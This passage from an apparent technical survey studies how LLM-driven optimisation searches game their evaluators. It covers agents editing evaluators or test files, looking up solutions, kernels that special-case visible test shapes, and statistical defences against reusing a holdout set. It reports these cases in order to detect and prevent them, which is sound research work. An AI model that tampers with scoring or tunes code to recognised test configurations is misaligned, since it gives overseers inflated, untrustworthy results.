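The attacks ran for 120 episodes per regime with each of two language models, and the rates were identical for both. The 95% confidence interval for the fully locked regime is 0 to 3%, but it applies only to these scripts. Repeating a blocked attack provides very little evidence about whether the barrier would stop a different one. The experiment still shows that neither defence can replace the other.

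Atinafu and Cohen also told two ordinary agents to improve the metric, without suggesting tampering. These agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of their episodes, but the log contains no attempts to read test data during training. Half of all episodes ended with a compromised score when the evaluator was editable, and none did when it was locked.

The 50% figure is a poor guide to other agents. The models were TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, both tiny by 2026 standards. The rate was also exactly 50% for both models, in a pool split equally between two agent designs. If one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did, the rate would be the same, and it would mostly reflect the mix of agents. The zero for leakage may be an undercount, because the log can miss files that a second program opens for the training code.

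Control agents that edited nothing triggered no false alarms. In the mutable regime, however, the reported score still differed from the reference in 11 of their 240 episodes. These episodes show that a mismatch alone does not prove tampering, so the benchmark seems right to label them inconclusive.

Full locking added about 2% to the median running time of the control agents. For the ordinary agents, the two regimes that lock the evaluator added 25 to 31%, while denying access to test data added only a few per cent. Most of the overhead therefore comes from the trusted scoring. On a fixed compute budget, a 31% overhead means about a quarter fewer candidates. That is a real loss, though smaller than wasting the whole budget on optimising a corrupted score.

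### Injecting the evaluation settings at run time

Sometimes the candidate is the entire experiment, and separating it from the evaluator is awkward. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, built a search around the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight GPUs. A valid entry has to reach a validation loss of 3.28. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, that loss is

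$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

The candidate is the whole training program, and the LLM may edit any part of it. The LLM could therefore change almost everything in the formula: the validation text, the sequence length, the loss function, or the mask that hides $x_i$ from the model while it predicts $x_i$. Each change could lower $L$ without improving the model.

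The evaluator injects its own settings when the program runs, overriding any earlier edits. It fixes the training data, the validation data and the validation sequence length, and substitutes its own loss function. It also blocks changes to the masks that control which tokens the model can see. With these guards in place, a run of about 900 programs cut the best training time from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds, mainly by storing some large weight matrices at lower precision.

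Injection also blocks some legitimate ideas, because it replaces a candidate's loss function whether that function is dishonest or would improve training. Jin and colleagues accept this trade-off and suggest that a future evaluator could test whether a new function is equivalent to the standard one. A more basic weakness is that injection protects only the settings someone thought to list, and the injected function still runs inside the candidate's program. Saving the trained model and computing its loss in a separate process would be safer.

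### How often agents cheat

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published some of the few available figures on how often AI agents cheat on evaluations. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how CAISI staff used an LLM-based tool to search the logs of past agent evaluations. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating. The figures are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed some cases.

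| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

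The small percentages come from very few runs. In CAISI's detailed results, the 0.1% is two runs of OpenAI's o3 and the 0.2% is five runs of o4-mini, out of 2,490 runs by five models. Those five runs are 1% of o4-mini's own total. Some of the cases broke no stated rule, because CAISI had not told agents working on Cybench to avoid published solutions.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All five models on SWE-bench Verified edited test files at least once, but none of the edits helped because the benchmark restores those files before grading, which is a simpler form of the evaluator lock. On Cybench, CAISI also found that someone had left a solution in a configuration file the agents could open.

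These agents worked on separate tasks, and no search was choosing among their attempts. Selection makes a low rate much more serious. If each candidate independently has probability $q$ of exploiting a loophole, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates does so is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.2\%$ and 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one exploits the evaluator is about 86%, and one is enough if its score beats the rest. Real candidates are not independent, since each descends from earlier ones and feedback can steer the search towards a loophole. The calculation still shows why an exploit rate that hardly affects a benchmark average can decide the outcome of a search.

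CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends restoring the files used in scoring, deleting leftover solutions and limiting internet access. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. It allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites in its cybersecurity evaluations, because agents had legitimate uses for the internet, such as reading documentation.

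### What isolation leaves open

Sakana's follow-up paper shows how much speed-ups can be inflated even when no candidate touches the scorer. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded every task with certain faults, such as outputs that barely vary or a needlessly slow reference program. Their appendix lists 88 such tasks.

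One excluded task applies the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Its list has only one number, so the result is always $e^x/e^x = 1$. The winning kernel used the constant 1 and ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. Another task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal one, which the PyTorch reference does inefficiently. A kernel that avoided the unnecessary work ran 51 times faster. Sakana's original announcement had reported a speed-up of about 57 times for diagonal multiplication, among its largest gains. Neither result depends on hidden files or altered scoring code, so even a perfect sandbox would not have stopped either.

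Isolation also cannot stop the largest group of rejected kernels in *SOL-ExecBench*. These 259 kernels computed at lower precision than the task required and converted the result back, so the output check has to catch them. Poolside likewise found more exploits after removing the version histories, and concluded that patching the benchmark could not fix the deepest ones.

KernelBench also tests each task on only one input configuration. A candidate has to receive its input, so no sandbox can hide the input's size, and a kernel can contain code that works only for that size.

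## Programs that recognise the test configuration

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. The kernel checks whether its input has the shape that KernelBench uses and, if it does, returns the input untouched. The output is correct because KernelBench fills its inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU would not change. The measured speed-up was 374 times.

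A *fingerprint* is behaviour, like this, that depends on recognising the test case or configuration. Fingerprints can appear without a long search. GPT-5.5 wrote the ReLU kernel from a single prompt with no feedback, and the only selection was keeping the fastest correct kernel out of five.

An evaluator can check whether the winning program recognises the test configuration by running it on a configuration the search never measured. Gallego's *Gaming Without an Attacker*, the study of kernel searches in which no prompt asked for gaming, did this systematically and then identified the cause of each failure.

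### One hidden configuration per task

The study has 22 tasks. Ten are scientific computations from *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), and twelve are cryptographic, mostly building blocks of zero-knowledge proofs (which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it). The kernels are written in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs.

Each task has three visible configurations and one hidden one. The hidden one may differ in input size, the prime used for arithmetic, or the distribution of the data. The kernel reads its parameters at run time, and the task description requires it to work for general values.

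Let $f_i(c)$ be the speed of kernel $c$ in visible configuration $i$, as a fraction of the most the chip could achieve. The search maximises the geometric mean

$$S(c) = \sqrt[3]{f_1(c)\, f_2(c)\, f_3(c)},$$

which drops to zero if any of the three outputs is wrong. After the last round, the harness runs the final winner $c^*$ once in the hidden configuration $h$. Two ratios compare the winner with the starting kernel $c_0$:

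$$\text{visible speed-up} = \frac{S(c^*)}{S(c_0)}, \qquad \text{hidden speed-up} = \frac{f_h(c^*)}{f_h(c_0)}.$$

Gallego ran one search for each pairing of task and model, all on a single chip (an Apple M1 Pro). Most searches had 10 to 15 rounds, though one fluid-simulation task had 25. Of the 65 searches that finished, 53 produced a "win", meaning a visible speed-up of at least 1.05. In 16 of the 53 wins (30%), the hidden speed-up was below 1.05 or the output was wrong. The standard 95% interval for that share is about 20% to 44%, which is probably too narrow because wins on the same task are not independent.

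### How the gains disappeared

Gallego sorts the cases into four grades, plus a benign category. Grade A covers nine kernels that were fast only in the visible configurations, and grade B covers two that gave wrong output in the hidden test. Grade C covers four that passed the hidden test because the task description had disclosed it. Grade D covers three whose strategies suited the statistics of the visible tests. The table gives examples.

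| Task and model | Grade | Visible speed-up | Hidden speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | A | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | A | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| Binary-field multiplication, Opus 4.7 | A | 2.10 | 0.34 |
| Lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | B | 36.5 | wrong output |
| Keccak hashing, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | D | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Number-theoretic transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | benign | 1.40 | 1.01 |

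Sumcheck is a protocol for proving the value of a very large sum, and each round of the protocol multiplies entries from $d$ tables. All three visible configurations have $d = 2$. In round four of the search, Opus 4.7 added a branch with hand-written arithmetic for $d = 2$, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a slower general loop for everything else. The hidden configuration has $d = 3$ and a different prime, and the winning kernel ran 10% slower on it than the starting kernel. A real improvement was possible, since GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task achieved a speed-up of 4.28 on the hidden configuration.

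A neglected branch can be much slower than the starting kernel, as in the Fourier transform task. GPT-5.5 wrote fast routines for cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, and a direct calculation for any other size. The hidden cube has sides of 256, so it gets the direct calculation, which needs 256 multiplications for each output. The starting kernel goes through $\log_2 256 = 8$ short stages instead. The direct method does about 32 times as much arithmetic, and the winning program ran at less than a quarter of the starting kernel's speed.

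The binary-field kernel fell to 0.34 without any new branch. Opus 4.7 had rewritten a shared multiplication routine so that each thread keeps its own 16-entry lookup table. In the visible configurations, each thread contains three copies of this routine. The hidden configuration requires fifteen, which need more fast register space than a thread has, so some of the data spills into slower memory. Opus's written reasoning over all ten rounds does not mention the hidden mode. Gallego puts this case in grade A, although a second grader preferred D. "Fingerprint" seems the wrong word because the kernel does not recognise anything, but the practical damage is the same.

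For three of the searches, Gallego later measured the hidden speed of each successive incumbent. The visible and hidden speeds moved together until the offending edit, then diverged. This is better evidence for the diagnosis than the final scores alone, because it ties the loss to a particular edit.

In grade B, the untested code is wrong. The lookup-proof task involves arithmetic with one of two primes, only one of which appears in the visible configurations. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a branch for each prime, but in the branch that no visible test ran, a constant of about nine billion was off by 5. GPT-5.5 used the right constant on the same task and had a speed-up of 27.2 on the hidden configurations.

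The bucket-sum task, a grade D case, sorts points on an elliptic curve into buckets and adds up each bucket. The visible data spreads the points evenly, but the hidden data puts about 38% of them in a single bucket. Gemini's kernel assigns each bucket to one thread, which adds its points one after another, so on the hidden data most of the chip sits idle while one thread adds up the largest bucket. The kernel relies on a property of the visible data that the task did not guarantee, but its code does not test for a particular configuration.

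A gain on only the smallest test can also raise the geometric mean. Opus's kernel for the Ising model, a simulation of magnetism on a grid, was 4% slower than the starting kernel on both of the larger visible grids. Its mean speed-up across the three visible grids was still 1.13, which implies a speed-up of about 1.57 on the smallest, since $\sqrt[3]{1.57 \times 0.96 \times 0.96} \approx 1.13$. On the hidden grid it was again slower than the starting kernel, with a speed-up of 0.94.

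The two benign cases left little room for improvement in the hidden configuration. For the number-theoretic transform, memory bandwidth already limits the starting kernel at the hidden size, so no kernel can be much faster there. For the wave simulation, Opus's kernel and the starting kernel both reached 97% of the chip's limit.

Some of the smaller failures may be measurement noise. On a heat-flow task in *Metal-Sci*, neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 beat the starting kernel, so both searches returned it unchanged. The true hidden speed-up was therefore exactly 1, but Gallego measured 0.86 and 0.82. Five of the seven failures in the scientific suite have hidden speed-ups between 0.88 and 1.01, and errors of that size could have pushed some of them below the 1.05 threshold. The cryptographic timings look steadier, since repeated scores for an unchanged kernel varied by less than 1% on three of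 those tasks.

### When the task description gives the test away

Three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions mistakenly included details of the hidden configuration. The description for Keccak, a family of hash functions, included the variant used in the hidden test, SHAKE128. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a branch for SHAKE128, and its hidden speed-up was higher than its visible one. The description for Kyber, an encryption standard, gave the modulus as "3329 or 8380417". The visible tests used 3329, and the other value belongs to Dilithium, a related signature standard. GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each modulus, and its kernel passed with a hidden speed-up of 4.08.

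GPT-5.5's kernel is good for someone who needs only Kyber and Dilithium, but the hidden test no longer measures how the kernel handles a value it wasn't specifically written to handle.

To test the effect of disclosure, Gallego then reran the search with all three models on the three affected tasks, once with the original description and once with the hidden configuration redacted. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winners contained special code for the hidden configuration. With the redacted descriptions, the same four pairs of model and task produced winners without it. Disclosure therefore seems to have caused the special code.

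The effect of disclosure on performance is much less clear. Seven of nine winners passed the hidden test with disclosure, and eight of nine passed without it. All three failures were on Kyber.

| Model, on the Kyber task | Hidden speed-up, disclosed | Hidden speed-up, redacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Opus 4.7 | wrong output | 2.29 |

Gallego highlights the first row as proof that the leak had hidden a real failure. GPT-5.5's fall from 2.31 to 0.68 fits that account, because the redacted winner was tuned only for 3329. But the figures for the other two models rose, and each entry comes from one search, so the differences between runs may well be larger than any effect of redaction on speed.

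Redaction, however careful, also cannot stop a model from guessing a standard value. One task uses WOTS, a signature scheme built from chains of hashes, and its hidden configuration has a digest width of 32 bytes. GPT-5.5 wrote code for that width even when the description did not mention it, presumably because 32 bytes is standard in a well-known scheme of this kind. It tuned its code for every width, and the code ran just as fast in the hidden configuration as in the visible ones.

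### Why 30% is not a rate of gaming

Gallego at one point calls the 30% "a true reflection of spontaneous gaming", but the paper's own grades contradict this. Two of the 16 failures were benign, and three more were strategies that didn't identify any configuration. The four grade C kernels contained special code for the hidden test, but count as successes because they passed it. Removing the five and adding the four gives 15 of 53, or 28%. This is close to 30% only by coincidence, since the two figures count different sets of programs.

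A kernel can also lose most of its speed-up on the hidden test and still count as a success under the 1.05 threshold. On the bucket-sum task, Opus's kernel went from a visible speed-up of 8.36 to a hidden one of 1.18. The reason was much the same as for Gemini's kernel. Opus's had set aside a fixed amount of space on the assumption that the data would be evenly spread. Opus's lookup-proof kernel also passed, though its speed-up fell from 44.0 to 4.80. That is still a large improvement, but a user who had seen only the first figure would be disappointed.

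The grades are partly a matter of judgement. A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned them under written rules and had to cite specific code or measurements for each, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second automated grader, without access to the paper or the first grades, gave the same grade in 15 of 21 cases and agreed on whether the case was gamed or benign in 18. Two of the disagreements were over grade D kernels in the scientific suite, which the second grader attributed to noise. Given the heat-flow result, that explanation is at least as plausible as Gallego's.

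Gallego also repeated three of Opus's cryptographic searches to see how much the results depended on chance. The WOTS search again produced a kernel that transferred well. The new sumcheck winner had no branch for $d = 2$, but it used a faster multiplication for the visible prime only, and its speed-up was 5.3 on the visible tests and 0.89 on the hidden ones. In the binary-field search, none of the ten new candidates beat the starting kernel, so there was no speed-up that could fail to transfer. Gallego concludes that the gap between visible and hidden speed comes from the task and the selection pressure rather than from chance. The sumcheck result supports this, but one recurrence in two attempts is weak evidence for a general rule.

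### Choosing what to hide

A hidden configuration is useful only if the model that writes the candidates cannot guess it. Lattice cryptography has only a few standard moduli, such as 3329, 8380417 and 12289, so a model can write a branch for each one. If the evaluator picks an input size at random from 100,000 equally likely values, ten branches that each check for one size have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Gallego proves a version of this argument for programs that check for individual configurations. The proof does not cover programs that test for a range of sizes or rely on the statistics of the data.

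Test sizes need some care, because programmers and benchmarks tend to use round numbers. GPT-5.5's kernels for the Ising model and for a fluid simulation had special code for the visible grids, whose sides were powers of two. Neither kernel had a fast path for the hidden grids, whose sides were 1,536 and 192, which are not powers of two.

A hidden test size can be easy to guess even when it differs from the visible ones. In a statistical sampling task, the visible problems had 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and the hidden one had 24. Opus 4.7 treated every unlisted dimension as 32 and returned wrong samples. GPT-5.5 wrote dedicated code for 24, alongside a general fallback, and achieved a speed-up of 18.6 on the hidden problem. Gallego reports disclosures only in the cryptographic suite, so GPT-5.5 may have guessed 24 because it was the missing multiple of 8.

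Unusual input sizes are a good test of a kernel, but a poor result on one does not establish that the search adapted to the visible tests. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), models generated matrix-multiplication kernels for ten input sizes, and three values of the main tuning parameters accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. The models apparently reuse familiar settings whatever size the prompt specifies.

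Researchers disagree about whether to vary input sizes. Zhang and colleagues keep them fixed because they consider writing a kernel for one shape legitimate optimisation. Their hidden tests change only the input values, multiplying them by 3, 0.01 or −1. The negative inputs expose the ReLU shortcut. On KernelBench's single-operation tasks, the added tests alone reduced GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17. But a kernel that gives wrong answers at every other size would still pass these tests.

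*Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposed specification language for kernels, takes the opposite approach by having each task declare which shapes a kernel must support. The evaluator tests some of the declared shapes that the benchmark left out, so a kernel that works only at the benchmark's shapes fails. This seems the better default, because it settles whether specialising for a shape counts as progress before anyone looks at a score. Specialising is real progress if the task declares only one shape, but it was not in Gallego's tasks, which asked for general kernels.

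Varying the shape works well for checking correctness, at least in a controlled test. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes an evaluator that generates random shapes consistent with each operation. In a collection of 24 kernels, it caught all nine faulty ones and passed all fifteen correct ones. The collection was small and purpose-built, so the result is weak evidence of how common such faults are in practice. Some benchmarks already hide part of their tests. *CANN Bench* (2026), which covers kernels for neural processing units, separates public from hidden cases and can also refresh the inputs.

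### Measuring speed as well as correctness

All nine grade A kernels gave correct output in the hidden configuration. Eight were slower than the starting kernel and the ninth was about as fast. An evaluator that checked only correctness there, as Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests do, would have accepted all nine.

The hidden test therefore has to measure speed against the starting kernel, so noise is again a problem. A rule that rejected any kernel below 0.9 would have rejected the unchanged heat-flow program twice. For the cryptographic suite, Gallego takes the median of ten timed runs, repeats the whole measurement three times and reports the middle result. Timing the starting kernel against itself in the same session would show how large a difference noise alone can produce.

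### Instructions and code scans

The sumcheck task description forbade kernels from fixing configuration values at compile time. Opus's winning kernel complied by reading $d$ at run time, but then branched on its value. This shows that a rule about how code is written does not reliably control what the code does. Gallego concludes that rules in the prompt do not help, which is stronger than the evidence allows, because no prompt in the study prohibited tuning for the visible configurations and the study did not compare results with and without such a rule. The prompts also told the models exactly how the score worked.

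Scanning the code takes little effort and catches more. Gallego found that a single text search for branches on configuration values flags every winner that has an explicit fingerprint, before anyone runs the hidden test. The search misses the binary-field kernel, which has no such branch. It can flag the second branch in Gemini's lookup-proof kernel but can't detect that one constant in it is slightly wrong. It also flags good kernels, such as GPT-5.5's WOTS kernel, which has separate code for each digest width. A flag is therefore a reason to test a kernel further, and kernels that aren't flagged still need the hidden test.

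Scans are most useful while the search is still running. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares two detectors in kernel searches: a language model that reads the code and a check for speeds beyond the hardware's physical limit. The speed check flagged fewer candidates, because most gaming attempts did not exceed the limit. The language model also distinguished new shortcuts from inherited ones, and its results showed that once a search had found a shortcut, later candidates kept it. Gallego's sumcheck branch appeared in round four, so a scan then could have flagged it before the remaining rounds built on it.

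## Selection luck and what repeated scoring gives away

An evaluator can check every output correctly and keep its answers private, but still overstate how good the winner is because of selection luck. How much it overstates depends on how many candidates the search compares and how many cases the test contains.

### The best of a hundred

Suppose a test has 400 questions and a candidate's true accuracy is 80%. The standard error of its measured accuracy is

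$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02,$$

or two points. Now suppose that 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% and make their errors independently. Most will score between 76% and 84%, but the best will score about 85%, although it is no better than the rest.

For $N$ independent, normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected maximum is approximately $\mu + s\,K(N)$, where

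$$K(N) = z\!\left(\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\left[\,z\!\left(\tfrac{1}{eN}\right) - z\!\left(\tfrac{1}{N}\right)\right].$$

Here $z(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$, $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant and $e \approx 2.718$. The formula appears in *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) and comes from Bailey and López de Prado's work on trading strategies that look good only because someone tried many of them. It gives these values for the 400-question test.

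| Candidates compared | $K(N)$ | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 83.1% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 85.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 87.7% |

The growth is slow, roughly proportional to $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. A larger test helps more. With 1,600 questions, the standard error halves and the best of 100 candidates scores about 82.5%.

If the candidates really do differ, picking the highest scorer tends to pick a better-than-average candidate. Suppose that true accuracy also varies from candidate to candidate, with a standard deviation of two points around 80%. The top candidate out of 100 then scores about 87%, but its true accuracy is about 83.6%, so about half of its lead over the average is luck.

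A deterministic program gets the same score each time it runs on the same test, so rescoring it will not reveal this kind of luck. The luck comes from which 400 questions the test happens to contain, so detecting it requires new questions.

Candidates in a real search are rarely independent, since most are edits of earlier ones. In Gençay's searches for trading strategies, about 100 candidates produced only six to eight effectively independent series of returns. Seven independent candidates on the 400-question test would give a best score of just under 83%, so calculating from the raw number of candidates can considerably overestimate how much luck raises the best score.

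### How feedback makes it worse

Unlike the candidates in that example, each new candidate in a search depends on earlier test scores, so small gains from chance features of the test can add up to a large false gain.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrate this with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1. No classifier can truly beat 50% accuracy on such data. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and a size of at least 0.01 in both sets. It then built a classifier that took a vote among the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set but about 50% on fresh data.

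The correlation of a random attribute with the label has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, and the attributes that pass the threshold have an average correlation of about 0.015 on the holdout set. Each attribute is worthless alone, but together the 500 votes lean towards the right answer by $500 \times 0.015 \approx 7.6$, against a random spread of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$. This lean is a third of a standard deviation, enough to make the combined vote right 63% of the time on the holdout set. The analyst used an ordinary procedure and was not trying to cheat.

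### Counting the leaked bits

Gallego, whose kernel experiments the previous section describes, also proves a limit on this kind of inflation. Suppose the test has $n$ instances drawn at random, and the search receives at most $k$ bits of feedback in total. Then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2n}},$$

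as a fraction of the score range.

The proof treats the proposer, including its random choices, as a fixed rule. The proposer has one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates after a one-bit answer, then four possible third ones, and so on. Ten rounds make a tree of 1,023 possible candidates, plus the starting program. The whole tree is fixed before anyone draws the test, so no candidate in it depends on the test. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given candidate's score is too high by more than $r$ is at most $e^{-2nr^2}$. The tree has at most $2^{k+1}$ candidates, so the chance that any of their scores is too high by that much is at most $2^{k+1}e^{-2nr^2}$. Setting this equal to $\beta$ and solving for $r$ gives the bound. It holds for every path through the tree, including the one an actual search follows.

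If the evaluator returns only whether the challenger beat the incumbent in each of ten rounds, then $k = 10$. Keeping the margin $r$ to 0.1 of the score range with 95% confidence then requires about 530 instances. Gallego's harness had three, which gives an $r$ of 1.33, more than the entire score range. The harness also returned three speeds per round rather than one bit. Counting each speed as a 64-bit number gives 1,920 bits over ten rounds, which would require about 67,000 instances for the same 0.1 margin.

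The last figure is very pessimistic, because most digits of a measured speed are noise and no language model could exploit them all. The theorem also assumes a random sample of instances, while the three kernel configurations were chosen by hand. And it assumes that the proposer's choices depend on the test only through the feedback, which is false if the model saw the test during training. But when these assumptions hold, the theorem applies regardless of the proposer's ability or goals, which is true of few other guarantees.

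### An attack that needs one bit per round

Gallego also proves that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. The proof constructs a proposer that receives one bit per round and produces a candidate with an inflated score but no real advantage.

It relies on the strong assumption that the test instances fall into $m$ equally likely groups that a program can recognise, and that a program can score $\sigma$ above a base score on any chosen groups and $\sigma$ below it on others. The proposer sorts the groups into pairs. For each pair, it compares a neutral program with one that does well on the first group and badly on the second. The result shows which group is more common in the test. The final candidate does well on the more common group of every pair and badly on the other.

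Across all possible instances the groups are equally common, so the gains and losses cancel and the candidate's true score is exactly the base score. On the test itself, its expected score is higher by at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}.$$

With 48 instances in 12 groups, six comparisons are enough for the attack. If $\sigma$ is half the score range, the theorem guarantees an average inflation of about 3 points out of 100. In Gallego's simulation, it was about 14.

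A program can easily satisfy the first half of the assumption if it can read its own input size or modulus. Deliberately doing badly on some groups is less natural, although a neglected slow branch has the same effect. The theorem shows that the inflation is possible, but not that a language model will find it. It also requires at least four instances per group, which excludes the kernel suites. Those suites test only three fixed configurations, so a kernel can target all of them without finding out which are common.

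Unguessable test values defeat the attack, for the reason given in the previous section. If a program can only name individual values, can name at most $L$ of them, and each value has probability at most $p$, the expected inflation is at most $2\sigma L\sqrt{p/n}$. With 128 named values, 2,048 test instances and 100,000 equally likely input sizes, this bound is 0.018σ. If the values come from 128 equally likely options that the programs can list, the attack is guaranteed an inflation of at least 0.031σ, and it reached about 0.14σ in simulation.

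An unguessable size is at best a partial defence, because programs can escape this limit by recognising ranges instead of single values. Gallego simulated both kinds of program on 25,600 equally likely values, with 50 bits of feedback. Programs that named single values achieved 2% of $\sigma\sqrt{k/n}$, the scale of the attack, while those that split the values into equal ranges achieved 79%.

### Rules for reusing a test

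The simplest remedy is to draw new instances for every round, so that no candidate can have adapted to them. The only luck left comes from picking the highest score. Scoring the incumbent again on the same new instances makes the comparison fair. A program can easily generate thousands of new inputs for a sorting routine, but 1,000 rounds with 500 new human-labelled questions each would need half a million labels.

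Fewer rounds and coarser feedback both reduce $k$. The margin grows with $\sqrt{k}$, so halving the number of rounds shrinks it by about 30%, but also gives the search fewer chances to find a real improvement. Coarser feedback gives a language model less information about what went wrong.

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem because contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. The competition site Kaggle limited the rate of submission and rounded scores to five decimal places. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) call such limits poorly understood heuristics. They show that rounding this fine still allows an attack that inflates a contestant's score by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of test labels. With 4,000 test labels, their proof of the attack applies unless scores are rounded to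 steps coarser than about 0.016.

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, a reusable holdout procedure that keeps the holdout set behind an interface. It also requires a training set whose scores the search may see freely.

1. For each candidate, compute the average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (with some random noise added), return the training score.
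3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, and reduce a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

A candidate that does equally well on both sets therefore reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one record would barely change the probability of any answer, so a search can't adapt much to individual records.

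Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the candidate's true score until the budget runs out. The number of queries can be exponential in the size of the holdout set, provided that the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score. However, Dwork and colleagues used a threshold and noise level below what their proof requires, so the result is evidence for the method but isn't covered by the theorem.

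The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's rule, is simpler and adds no noise. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, and rounds the published score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the step is 0.05, there can be at most about 20 improvements, however many submissions arrive. This allows far fewer possible feedback histories than giving each submission its own score.

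The guarantee covers only the best score so far. With a suitable step size, the error in that score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions, however the submissions were chosen. No rule can guarantee an error below order $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$, even when the submissions are fixed in advance.

The drawback is that small real improvements go unrecognised. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that doesn't need a chosen step size and instead requires a lead of at least one standard error. Suppose two programs give different results on 40 of 400 questions. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.6 points, so the challenger must be ahead by at least seven questions. A challenger with a true lead of two questions will usually miss that threshold. The threshold is still not very strict, since a challenger with no real advantage passes it about 15% of the time in a single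 comparison.

Blum and Hardt ran this version on 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and it changed only a few places in the top ten. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm. The Ladder did help against their simulated attack, where its scores stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

An automated search works much like a Ladder if it promotes only challengers with a clear lead and hides the scores of the others. Blum and Hardt suggest this practice as one reason heavily reused tests sometimes hold up well. Parallel runs weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the sample size sufficient for the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Running forty searches with separate Ladders on the same test and later combining their results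 is like being one contestant with forty accounts.

We can compare the theorems by the number of instances each needs for a margin of 0.1 of the score range with 95% confidence. These figures come from putting numbers into the published bounds.

| Rule | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the final winner, once, on fresh instances | 150 | 150 |
| Fix all candidates before drawing the test | 500 | 840 |
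| Return one bit per round | 35,000 | 35 million |
| Ladder, with the best step size | 43,000 | 67,000 |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of ten | 17 million | 28 million |

The guarantees differ slightly, since the first three only prevent overstatement while the last two limit errors in both directions. The sizes listed are sufficient, but real searches may need far less data. The Ladder's bound is better than the one for plain one-bit feedback only in searches longer than about 1,250 rounds, and the proof for Thresholdout is of little practical use at this scale. The first row needs by far the least data, but the search can use that test only once, so the test cannot guide it.

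These rules address scores that are high only because of the particular sample used, but they don't stop a candidate from exploiting a scoring flaw, because the exploit works on fresh instances too.

### Putting the correction inside the search

The rules above limit the information the search receives. Another approach is to provide the scores but raise the acceptance standard as the search tries more candidates. Researchers in finance usually apply such a correction after a search has finished, but Gençay applied it during the search.

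In the main experiments, a language model proposed trading strategies for 453 US stocks, and the evaluator simulated them on data from 2017 to 2021. The score was the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, adjusted to a yearly scale. Data from 2022 to 2025 served as the final test. After $N$ candidates whose scores have variance $V$, the acceptance bar is

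$$B = \sqrt{V}\,K(N),$$

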